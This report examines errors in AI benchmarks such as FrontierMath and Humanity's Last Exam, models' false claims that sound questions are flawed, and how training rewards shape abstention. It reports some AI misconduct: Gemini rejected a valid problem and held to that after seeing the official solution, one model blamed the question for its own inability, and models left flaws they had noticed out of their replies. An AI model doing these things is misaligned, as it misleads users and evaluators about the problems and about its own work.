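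### A wrong key and a defective statement

Suppose a question gives a rectangle's perimeter as 20 and its area as 24, and the answer key lists "3 and 7". The sides are 4 and 6, so the question is sound and only the key is wrong. If the question instead has the earlier misprint, with an area of 30 and "4 and 6" in the key, the question itself is defective. The table shows the scores two replies get under binary grading.

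| Reply | Wrong key (area 24, key "3 and 7") | Defective statement (area 30, key "4 and 6") |
|---|---|---|
| "4 and 6" | True, scores 0 | False, scores 1 |
| "No such rectangle exists" | False, scores 0 | True, scores 0 |

The claim that a question is flawed scores 0 in both cases but is true only when the statement is defective. An audit that reports only the total number of faulty items therefore doesn't show how often such a claim would be right.

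### FrontierMath

Early checks of FrontierMath found few errors. Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported errors in 7 percent of the problems in the original release, including fatal ambiguities in the statement and faults in the answer key or the checking script.

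The result may have depended on what the reviewers counted. According to a summary on systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found 2 with wrong answers and 6 with missing assumptions. If this was the same review, the figure of 1 in 20 covers only the wrong answers, and including the problems with missing assumptions would raise it to 23 percent.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. For Version 2, released on June 12, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350.

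The announcements don't say how many flags people upheld. A third of 350 is about 117, so even if every flag in May was right, about 30 of the 147 faulty problems were found in some other way. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, but only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3, perhaps because a research-level problem is harder to repair.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and does not separate wrong answer keys from flawed problem statements. Both probably occurred, since the new version changed problem statements as well as the procedures for checking answers.

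Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed similar, so the old version had been a reasonable guide to which models were better at mathematics, though it understated how good they were. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. From repeated runs on the old problems, Epoch AI had estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70 percent of them. The errors presumably lowered that estimate.

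### Humanity's Last Exam

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a more detailed audit, partly separates the two defects. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question's statement, answer and reference solution separately, and several models tried the question eight times. Internal experts then decided whether both the statement and the answer were right.

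Only 668 questions passed without changes. For those that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

These counts do not mean that 73 percent of the exam was wrong, because the uncertain questions may be fine and some of the revised ones had a fault only in the reference solution, which graders don't use. The effect on scores is more informative, so the table gives the percentage of correct answers on the text-only questions before and after the revision.

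| Model | All questions | Questions with a revised statement or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gain on the whole exam as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The ranking of these six models did not change, and neither did the ranking on FrontierMath.

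For five of the six, the gain on all questions is 26 percent of the gain on the revised ones. This would happen if about 26 percent of the text questions had a new statement or answer and scores on the rest stayed the same. So roughly a quarter of the exam had a fault that could affect the score, not counting any faults among the uncertain questions.

The experts judged each question's statement and answer separately. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, they found more than 92 percent of the statements valid but 37 percent of the answers wrong. The figures for biology and medicine were almost the same. In these subjects, the typical fault was a wrong answer key for a valid question, so a model that claimed the question had no answer would usually have been mistaken.

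Statements in chemistry were valid less often, at 73 percent. The share was only 30 percent in physics and lower still in engineering and the humanities. But the experts labelled most of the other statements in those last three subjects uncertain rather than defective, so the split between valid and defective statements there is unknown.

The auditors judged the key wrong for one computer science question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original key was "less than always", because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences. The auditors changed it to "always", because a piece is always accepted when both models give it the same probability. An engineer might defend the original key as a description of real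 hardware, but the question has an answer under both interpretations.

A chemistry question, by contrast, gave inconsistent molecular masses, so no combination of the protein and the lipid could produce the stated total. The auditors corrected the masses so that three protein molecules and three lipid molecules add up to 101,553 daltons. A model that did the sum and reported a contradiction in the original question would have been right.

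Many other defects in the statements were less serious. In computer science, 95 percent were notation or formatting errors that obscured the meaning, though a reader can often work out what was intended. In physics, 57 percent were ambiguities, contradictions or missing details.

Wrong keys also make models look overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of its apparent overconfidence was justified confidence in answers marked wrong because of errors in the key. This weakens the earlier finding by Wang, Zhou and colleagues that models' stated confidence on this exam far exceeds their accuracy. Wrong keys do not fully account for that finding, because GPT-5.2's calibration error on all the text questions fell only from 45 to 36.

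### Why difficult benchmarks collect wrong keys

After the corrections, models did better on the questions that had been faulty than on the rest. If 26 percent of the text questions had been faulty, Grok 4.1 Fast got 43 percent of the corrected questions right and about 24 percent of the others, while GPT-5.2 got 52 percent of the corrected questions right and 40 percent of the others.

The way the organisers chose questions may explain this. They accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, which removes easy questions unless their keys are wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the organisers try them on a model that correctly answers 80 percent of all questions. The model matches the key on 760 of the 950 questions with correct keys, which leaves 190. All 50 questions with wrong keys survive if the model never makes the same mistake as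 the question's author. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 to 21 percent. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, it rises to 34 percent, so this kind of filter selects more strongly for errors as models improve.

The gains may also arise because the new keys lean towards what models tend to answer. Zhai and colleagues used models to propose some of the repairs and showed those models earlier model replies to the same question. People made the final decisions, which limits the problem but does not rule it out.

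Andrew White of FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, had blamed the filter in July 2025. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* reported that 29 percent of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects conflicted with published research. White also noted that the exam's reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes.

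The exam's creators responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18 percent. The two figures measure somewhat different things and come from different sets of questions. An answer can be right even if it conflicts with a published paper or an expert disagrees with it. Still, even the lower figure is large for an exam on which leading models were often only a few points apart. Neither figure separates wrong answer keys from defective question statements.

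One of FutureHouse's examples shows why it can be difficult to separate wrong answer keys from ambiguous questions. The question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, all very short-lived. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas. Someone who would answer "radon" would call the key wrong, while someone who thinks the wording leaves open whether a few artificial atoms count would call the question ambiguous.

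### A river that six pairs cannot cross

Testers can also create unanswerable questions by making a puzzle larger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this by accident in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. In one, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger groups. A program checked the moves in each reply and passed the reply only if they got everybody across.

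The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Suppose there are N pairs. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with his or her own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The trip that first divides the agents takes at most three of them and leaves at least N − 3. Unless all the agents return to the starting bank, the boat must then bring back one complete pair, which puts at least N − 2 agents on that bank. From then on, each trip across takes one pair and each trip back returns one. To finish, all the remaining agents must leave together in a boat that holds three, so N − 2 is at most 3 and N is at most 5.

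Alex Lawsen published the objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the boat is correct. The Apple team had scored models as failing puzzles that had no solution, and a model that proved a crossing impossible would also have scored zero.

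The Apple team's main result on this puzzle does not depend on the impossible sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with just three pairs, which need 11 crossings, yet it could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needs 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs during training. The failures at three to five pairs remain valid, but the zero scores from six pairs upwards do not measure reasoning because those puzzles have no solution.

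*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of Apple's experiments, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. Models solved some with more than 100 pairs. This shows less than it seems to, because a crossing that large needs a boat for at least four people, which makes the puzzle easy at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and they repeat this until everybody is over. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, so that part of Apple's finding largely held up.

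### How auditors find faulty items

The impossible crossings follow a simple rule, but most faulty questions share no feature that would let an auditor find them all at once. Researchers at Stanford therefore look for questions that an unusually large number of models get wrong. A language model then explains what may be wrong with each one, and people decide whether it is flawed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that 84 percent of the questions flagged in nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. This figure measures how accurate the flags were, not what share of all the questions were flawed. Like the similar checks by Lelièvre and colleagues, the method also misses defective questions that most models correct without saying so.

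OpenAI used the same combination of automated screening and human review to estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, are broken. Its *Separating signal from noise* advises developers to examine SWE-bench Pro results carefully. In programming benchmarks, the tests that check the code serve as the answer key, and they can be wrong or too lenient. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes finding incorrect and insufficient test cases in LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. Insufficient tests let bad solutions pass, so benchmark errors can raise scores as well as lower them.

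These figures are a poor basis for estimating the error rate of an average benchmark, because they all come from benchmarks that somebody had reason to audit, and several of those are unusually difficult. Routine checks may give better estimates. Epoch AI launched one set of these, called Benchmark Reviews, in October 2026, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What forced choice does to a faulty item

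When the answer key is wrong, a model under forced choice loses the point for a correct answer. A model that answered every text question in the original Humanity's Last Exam correctly would have scored little more than 74 percent, not counting points from revised questions whose original key was right.

A model can still score on a defective question by inferring what the author meant, as with the misprinted rectangle. The models in the audit matched the original key on 8 to 20 percent of the questions that later received a new statement or answer. Some of these matches are unremarkable because the revision only cleaned up the notation. In other cases, the model must have repaired the statement, made the same mistake as the author, or guessed the answer.

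Forced choice also discards evidence that an auditor could use. If several models independently answer that six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, a tester who reads those replies can check that claim. Scores of zero alone would make the puzzle seem too hard for the models.

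## When is a model's claim that a question is flawed itself wrong?

The proof that six pairs cannot cross the river takes only a few lines, so a tester can confirm it. Other claims that a question is flawed turn out to be wrong when someone checks them, even though they sound just as confident. Tests on sound questions have found that models wrongly call them flawed between 0.5 and 47 percent of the time.

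### How a sound question comes to look flawed

The simplest cause is a mistake in the model's working. For example, a sound question might describe a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24. A model that mistakenly halves the perimeter twice gets 5 as the sum of the two side lengths. From there it validly deduces that the area can't exceed 6.25, and so reports that the question contradicts itself.

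Google's Gemini wrongly rejected a Hungarian competition problem about a grasshopper that jumps around on the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. The problem is to determine whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive integer exactly once. After 20,000 tokens of reasoning, Gemini replied to a user that the problem was not solvable and that the published answer was wrong. It did not change its answer when given the official solution.

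Gemini had wrongly assumed that the density of visited numbers must approach 1. The grasshopper can jump far beyond every number it has visited, return to the smallest number it has missed, jump far out again, and then jump by the smallest length it has not yet used. If it goes far enough each time, no length repeats. Repeating this cycle eventually covers every number and every length, even though the visited numbers stay sparse, so the answer is yes.

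A model can also miss a convention. If the area is 25 instead of 24, the sides are 5 and 5. A model might answer that no rectangle fits because this shape is a square, but mathematicians count squares as rectangles.

A model may read a question too strictly and object to wording that most readers would understand. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a set of bioengineering questions, gives an example that asks what distribution "a node in a random network" follows. The keyed answer is the Poisson distribution. Strictly speaking, the distribution belongs to the node's number of links, not to the node itself, and in the standard model it is only approximately Poisson. But the other options are a power law, the normal distribution and the Bernoulli distribution, so a specialist would know what the author meant. A model that rejected the question would be right that the wording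 is imprecise but wrong to say that nobody could answer it.

Sometimes a model presents its own inability as a defect in the question, as gpt-oss-120b did with the mechanics problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and recorded how often a model reasoned about a question but reached no conclusion. The rate ranged from 0 percent for Grok 4.3 to 19.2 percent for GPT-5. Some of these replies concerned images that the model couldn't interpret, which is a limit of the model. Others were correct because a few questions relied on a result from an earlier question, and the models saw each question alone, without the necessary data.

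McGee and colleagues marked all these replies wrong. GPT-5 scored 67 percent and Grok 4.3 scored 78 percent. But GPT-5 was right on 49 of the 56 questions it answered (88 percent), while Grok 4.3 answered every question, including those that lacked data.

Finally, a model may reject a true premise because it became true after the model's training. For example, the name Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't appear in training data that end in early 2025. If a model trained on such data is asked how Gemini 3.7 Flash scored on a test, it may falsely reply that no such model exists. An accurate reply would be "I don't know of it."

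The bias test BBQ can detect a related error, answering "unknown" when the passage settles the question, because some versions of its questions include enough information to answer them. If the passage about the bombing added that police had found the detonator in one man's bag, for example, "unknown" would be the wrong answer. Accuracy on these versions does not show how often a model makes this error, because it can also lose points by choosing the wrong man.

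### From half a percent to 47 percent

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models as shopping and reading assistants. Each model saw a customer's history, a list of items and a request, with no instruction to look for problems. The test paired 400 of its flawed requests with sound versions that differed only in the flaw. In one pair, a customer is choosing between two weight benches. In the sound version, the customer asks for a weight limit of at least 500 pounds, and only one bench has a listed limit, of 600 pounds. In the flawed version, the customer asks for a bench that can support "my weight and the plates" without giving either weight.

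The models wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55 percent) and caught 2,176 of 4,400 flawed ones (49 percent), so about 99 percent of their complaints were correct. On the full set of 4,623 flawed requests, they caught 77 percent of those that depended on unavailable information, such as an article's reading time, but only 10 percent of those that left something unspecified.

Some of the missed flaws are debatable. For example, a shop assistant might sensibly recommend the bench with the 600-pound limit and mention the limit. Models had noticed others but did not report them. In seven models whose reasoning Chen and colleagues could read, 27 percent of the flaws noticed during reasoning never appeared in the final reply.

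A smaller test gave much less consistent results. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) asked five models from late 2024 and early 2025 to explain database queries about films and flag any errors. Of the 90 queries, 75 contained a planted error, such as an actor who "eats" a movie.

| Model | Faulty queries flagged (of 75) | Sound queries flagged (of 15) |
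|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 51 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 66 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 58 | 0 |
| DeepSeek reasoner (API) | 67 | 0 |

The false-alarm rates in the table range from 0 to 47 percent, but with only 15 sound queries, the differences between models are not statistically significant. Even a model with no false alarms could have a true rate of up to about 20 percent. Still, the model that flagged the most faulty queries flagged no sound ones, which suggests that a model can find most faults without raising many false alarms.

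Some of the complaints had no substance. Pusch and colleagues describe models that called a word misspelled and then "corrected" it to the same spelling, and models that quibbled about naming style. The researchers ignored such remarks when scoring the explanations because these were unlikely to mislead anyone.

The highest rate in a large test comes from *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and described each process in four ways: the program's code, the governing equations, a description in words, and a table of numerical results. All four agreed in an eighth of the test items, and one was corrupted in the rest. Eight open-weight models had to say whether the four matched and, if not, which one was inconsistent with the others.

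The models reported a mismatch in 47 percent of the consistent items, 63 percent of the items with corrupted code, and 88 percent of the items where the numbers came from a faulty program. A general tendency to report mismatches could therefore account for three quarters of the apparent success on the items with corrupted code and more than half on those with numbers from a faulty program.

Newer Qwen models did not have lower false-alarm rates than older ones of similar size, although they were better at naming the corrupted part once they had detected a mismatch.

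### Why the rates differ so much

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. In RPCBench, a model that detects nothing unusual recommends an item. In the simulation test, the model must fill in "yes" or "no" for whether the four representations agree, which forces a choice about whether there is a flaw. The low rate in RPCBench also fits the results of Fan and colleagues, in which models rejected at most 1.4 percent of sound school mathematics problems when the prompt did not mention flaws.

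Asking a model to look for errors does not always produce false alarms. Two of the five models in the database test raised none, and models raised only a few in the mechanics test after its prompt was changed to offer "flawed" as a reply.

Soundness is also harder to verify in some tests than in others. A model can check whether a café opens on Sundays by reading its listed hours. In the simulation test, it must decide whether a table of numbers matches a program and an equation. The table covers ten moments in time and gives no physical units, grid spacing or time step. Half of the prompts are longer than about 9,000 tokens. A model that fails to interpret such difficult evidence can easily report a mismatch that doesn't exist. In six of the eight models, the table received the most blame when it was not the corrupted part.

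The rate of 0.55 percent may also be too low for ordinary use, because the sound requests in RPCBench are probably clearer than what real customers write. One language model wrote the requests, another reviewed them, and the team dropped pairs with unnatural wording or an unclear error. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether each reply had detected a flaw. Their verdicts matched human ones for 95 percent of a sample of 500 replies, which is good agreement, but they may still have missed some complaints.

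None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so we don't know how much each factor contributes. A false-alarm rate applies mainly to the model, prompt and type of question used to measure it.

### What a flaw claim is worth

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false claims if most questions are sound. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of flawed questions and 5 percent of sound ones as flawed. If 100 of a benchmark's 2,000 questions are flawed, the model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 sound ones. Only 80 of its 175 claims, or 46 percent, are right.

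If 40 percent of the questions are flawed, the same model correctly rejects 640 and wrongly rejects 60, so 91 percent of its claims that a question is flawed are now right.

In general, if a share π of the questions is flawed, and the model rejects a share h of the flawed questions and a share f of the sound ones, the probability that a claim is right is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

The ratio h/f is the factor by which a claim multiplies the odds that a question is flawed. Here it is 80/5 = 16, and in RPCBench it is 91. For corrupted code in the simulation test it is 1.3, so a claim there is hardly any evidence of a flaw. The table applies the formula to the measured rates.

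| Test | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected | Claims right if 5% of items are flawed | Claims right if 40% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 80% | 5% | 46% | 91% |
| RPCBench, all models | 49% | 0.5% | 83% | 98% |
| Database queries, o1-preview | 88% | 7% | 41% | 90% |
| Database queries, DeepSeek-R1 70B | 68% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| Simulations, corrupted code | 63% | 47% | 7% | 47% |

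The last three columns for the database queries are rough estimates because they are based on 15 sound queries. All the tests also use planted flaws, which may be easier to detect than natural ones.

The right value of π is lower than the headline results of benchmark audits suggest, because those results also include wrong answer keys, and only defects in the question count here.

A claim that is right 46 percent of the time can still be useful to an auditor. In the example, an auditor who read the 175 rejected questions would find 80 of the 100 flaws, whereas 175 questions picked at random would contain about 9. But an evaluator who automatically dropped every rejected question would lose more good questions than flawed ones.

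A model's claim that a question is flawed can be much more reliable when a second model agrees. If two models each have a ratio of 16 and make their mistakes independently, their combined ratio is 16 × 16 = 256. When both call a question flawed, they are then right 93 percent of the time, even if only 5 percent of questions are flawed. Real models share training data and tendencies, so the true figure is lower.

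### Checking a claim

In mathematics, a model's claim that a question is flawed can usually be proved or refuted, so nobody has to rely on these probabilities. The type of claim determines what evidence is needed.

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | Two cases that fit all the data but have different answers | A derivation showing that the answer is always the same |
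| The data contradict each other | A derivation of something false from the data | One case that fits all the data |

A perimeter of 20 alone does not determine a rectangle's area, because sides of 5 and 5 give an area of 25 while sides of 4 and 6 give 24. A model's claim that a question gives too little information is wrong if the answer can be derived from what is given. Suppose a question gives a rectangle's perimeter as 28 and its diagonal as 10, and asks for the area. A model objects that neither side is given. If the sides are a and b, then a + b = 14 and, by Pythagoras, a² + b² = 100. Since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, we get 196 = 100 + 2ab, so the area ab is 48.

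Claims that a question contradicts itself work the other way round, because a single example can refute them. A rectangle with sides of 4 and 6 refutes the claim that no rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24, and the checker doesn't need to find the error in the model's reasoning. If the question gives an area of 30 instead, the claim is correct, but no search for examples can confirm it. The checker can confirm it by deriving that a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 has an area of at most 25.

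A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer, makes the derivation more trustworthy. The user enters the question's data as assumptions, here that a and b are real numbers with a + b = 10 and ab = 30, and then proves a false statement from them. If the program accepts the proof, the assumptions contradict each other.

However, the program cannot check that the assumptions match the question, so a person still has to compare the formal version with the original wording. If the area is 22, the sides are 5 + √3 and 5 − √3, and the question is sound. But if someone entered a and b as whole numbers, the program would accept a correct proof of a contradiction, since no two whole numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 22. Conversely, if the area is 30, the question is contradictory, but entering a and b as complex numbers would remove the contradiction. Finding an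 example that fits the data proves that they are consistent, but failing to derive a contradiction does not.

### When no proof is available

Claims about ambiguous wording or changing medical advice can seldom be proved, so auditors rely on second opinions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested language models on 3,076 medical exam questions and then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of them. It saw each question with its options and key, but not how other models had answered. It chose its own answer before judging the key, and it flagged 136 questions. A second reviewer, also a model, had instructions to defend the published key. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key, which happened for 125 of the 136 questions (92 percent).

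| Questions | Audited | Flagged | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 68 | 65 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The second reviewer was told to defend the key, which makes its review stricter than a simple request for confirmation. But two models can share a mistake, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the flags. In 45 of the questions whose flags stood, at least eight of the twelve tested models had chosen the same answer as the second reviewer. We would expect this agreement if the key was wrong or debatable, but also if the models had all learned the same error.

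The auditor flagged none of the 60 control questions, all of which every model had solved. This is reassuring, but these were the easiest questions, and the auditor's own answer probably matched the key on nearly all of them. A sound question that the auditor could not solve would be a harder test, but the controls included no questions that the tested models had missed.

Not all 125 flags mean that a question has no answer. The reviewers considered the answer key wrong in 22 cases and outdated in 3. In another 37 they found a second, equally defensible answer, and they judged the remaining 63 ambiguous or otherwise flawed. So a reply that the question had no answer would have been wrong for at least 25 of them. One of the questions that every model missed asks whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered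 "no". A specialist could decide which answer is right from the question as written.

Ye and colleagues asked human experts to review the 20 multiple-choice questions in BioEVAL that the fewest models had answered correctly and the 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. They mixed the two sets so that reviewers could not tell them apart. Experts from 17 groups cast 231 votes.

| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
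|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest for models | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 that every model answered correctly | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The experts attributed many of the failures shared by nearly all models to ambiguous phrasing, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. A model that called one of the hardest questions flawed would therefore often have had good reason.

The experts also wanted to revise a quarter of the questions that every model had answered correctly, whereas the model in the medical audit flagged none of the questions that every tested model had answered correctly. The benchmarks differ, and an expert may ask for better wording even when a question has a clear answer. But the difference suggests that when a model flags no easy questions, this may be partly because it overlooks defects that don't prevent it from guessing the expected answer.

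Experts also disagree with each other. On the questions that every model answered correctly, 22 percent of the votes were for something other than keeping the question unchanged. With a median of five votes per question, one or two reviewers could change the outcome. When a model claims that a question is ambiguous, there may be no verdict that every competent reader would accept.

### A formula that made no sense

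A claim that a question is flawed can be partly right. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems concerns Artin's conjecture, a statement about prime numbers. In early 2025, a critic with a background in competition mathematics wrote that the problem was nonsense as stated. The problem's author agreed that one formula made no sense and had it corrected, but thought it went too far to call the whole problem nonsense, because models had reportedly tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers. Those models had apparently inferred the intended formula from the context.

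The critic was right about the formula, and a strict reader could reasonably say that the question as originally worded had no definite answer. But readers could still work out the intended question. The approximate answers support the author on this point, because a model that had misunderstood the question would be unlikely to get close to the right number.

The critic's claim was correct and useful for an auditor, since the statement needed correcting. The best reply from a model under test would have identified the faulty formula, stated what was probably intended, and answered that version. A grader that accepts only "flawed" or only the keyed number would penalize part of that reply.

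The critic found the error in about five minutes, although the problem had been public for four months and apparently nobody had reported the error to Epoch AI. A lack of complaints about a published question is therefore weak evidence that it is sound, and a tester shouldn't dismiss a model's claim merely because nobody else has reported a flaw.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A model can correctly call a question flawed but give a false reason. Berman and colleagues found this in a second experiment, in which Gemini models judged whether simulation programs were physically valid. The models first read the code and could then run it or do other checks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected an invalid program at its higher reasoning setting, 21 percent of its explanations made a false claim about the code and 31 percent missed every planted defect that caused the failure.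 Often it correctly identified the results as wrong but attributed the error to a different part of the program. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least one real defect every time, and only 3 to 5 percent of its explanations contained a false claim. Another language model graded these explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A correct warning with a wrong explanation still helps someone who only wants to know whether to trust a simulation, but someone trying to fix the simulation could spend hours on the wrong line of code. A grader should therefore record the verdict and the reason separately. Chen and colleagues first score whether a reply detects a problem, and then score how well it identifies the cause, from 0 to 2. When the models detected a problem, they earned on average 84 percent of the available points for the cause.

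If the test is meant to measure whether a model can recognise flawed questions, a correct verdict with an invalid reason should not earn full credit. Suppose a model says that no rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30 because 30 is not a perfect square. No such rectangle exists, but the reason is false, and it would also rule out an area of 24, which a 4 by 6 rectangle has. This is easy to check when each flawed question is paired with a sound version, because the grader can apply the model's reason to the sound version. If the reason would rule out that version too, the model has not identified the flaw.

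The grader should also accept a real flaw that the tester did not plant. A model that names an unexpected flaw may have misread the question or found a mistake the tester made. Comparing its reason with the planted flaw can't show which happened, so somebody has to check whether the reason is correct.

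## Can training teach a model when to abstain?

Developers use graded answers to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A scoring rule that gives no credit for abstaining can therefore teach the model never to abstain, while a harsh penalty for errors can stop it from answering.

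### Why abstention disappears

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a mathematics problem, and a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to anything else. Two replies are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", so the average score is 0.25. The training update makes the two correct replies more likely, because they scored above the average, and the other six less likely. If no reply is correct, all eight score 0 and the update changes nothing. This rule can therefore make abstention less likely, but never more likely.

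*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with such a rule to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Accuracy rose from 49 to 60 percent, but abstention fell from about 8 percent to almost zero.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how ordinary training affects a model's handling of unanswerable problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems by deleting a necessary fact, making such a fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question.

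One original problem describes a list of consecutive positive integers that starts at 1. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 7/17. The list must run to 69, and the erased number is 7. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so a list from 27 to 44 with 37 erased also fits. After ordinary training, a model treated the list as having 18 numbers and answered 37.

Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87 percent of o3-mini's alterations successful. Some of the remaining problems probably still had answers, and training on those would have rewarded the model for abstaining when an answer existed.

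Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent after training on sound problems only. Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates can fall by more than 80 percent, although some models rarely refused even before training.

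They then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows results, in percent, for ordinary training and for training on this mixture. SelfAware consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, and AMC 23 is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SelfAware | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
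| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

A small share of unanswerable problems in the training data was enough to teach the three larger models to abstain, while the smallest needed about 30 percent. Larger shares lowered accuracy on answerable problems more. At 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B's average on those problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent.

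Shi and colleagues did not report how many of the lost points were false refusals. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88 percent of GSM8K, so it refused at most 12 percent, but it could have refused up to 53 percent of AMC 23, where it solved 47 percent.

### A reward with three outcomes

The training mixture requires someone to label which problems are unanswerable. A reward with three outcomes needs no such labels. As in tests with an error penalty, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. With L = 1, the eight replies from before (two correct, five wrong, one abstention) lead to the following update:

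1. The scores add up to 2 − 5 + 0 = −3, so the average is −0.375.
2. Each correct answer beats the average by 1.375, the abstention beats it by 0.375, and each wrong answer falls short by 0.625.
3. The update makes correct answers and abstention more likely, and wrong answers less likely.

On an easier problem with six correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.625. The abstention is now below average, so it becomes less likely. In general, abstention becomes more likely when the share of correct answers among those given is below the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 75 percent, so abstention becomes more likely even if five of seven answers (71 percent) are right. But the model must abstain at least occasionally, or the update has no abstention to reinforce.

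Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model with L = 1. It answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and 19 percent wrongly, and abstained on 24 percent. Compared with two-outcome training, it gave about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold from 50 percent to 25 and 75 percent. The model then abstained on 15 and 34 percent of the questions, respectively. They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but their measure of success also scores abstention as 0, which favours that choice.

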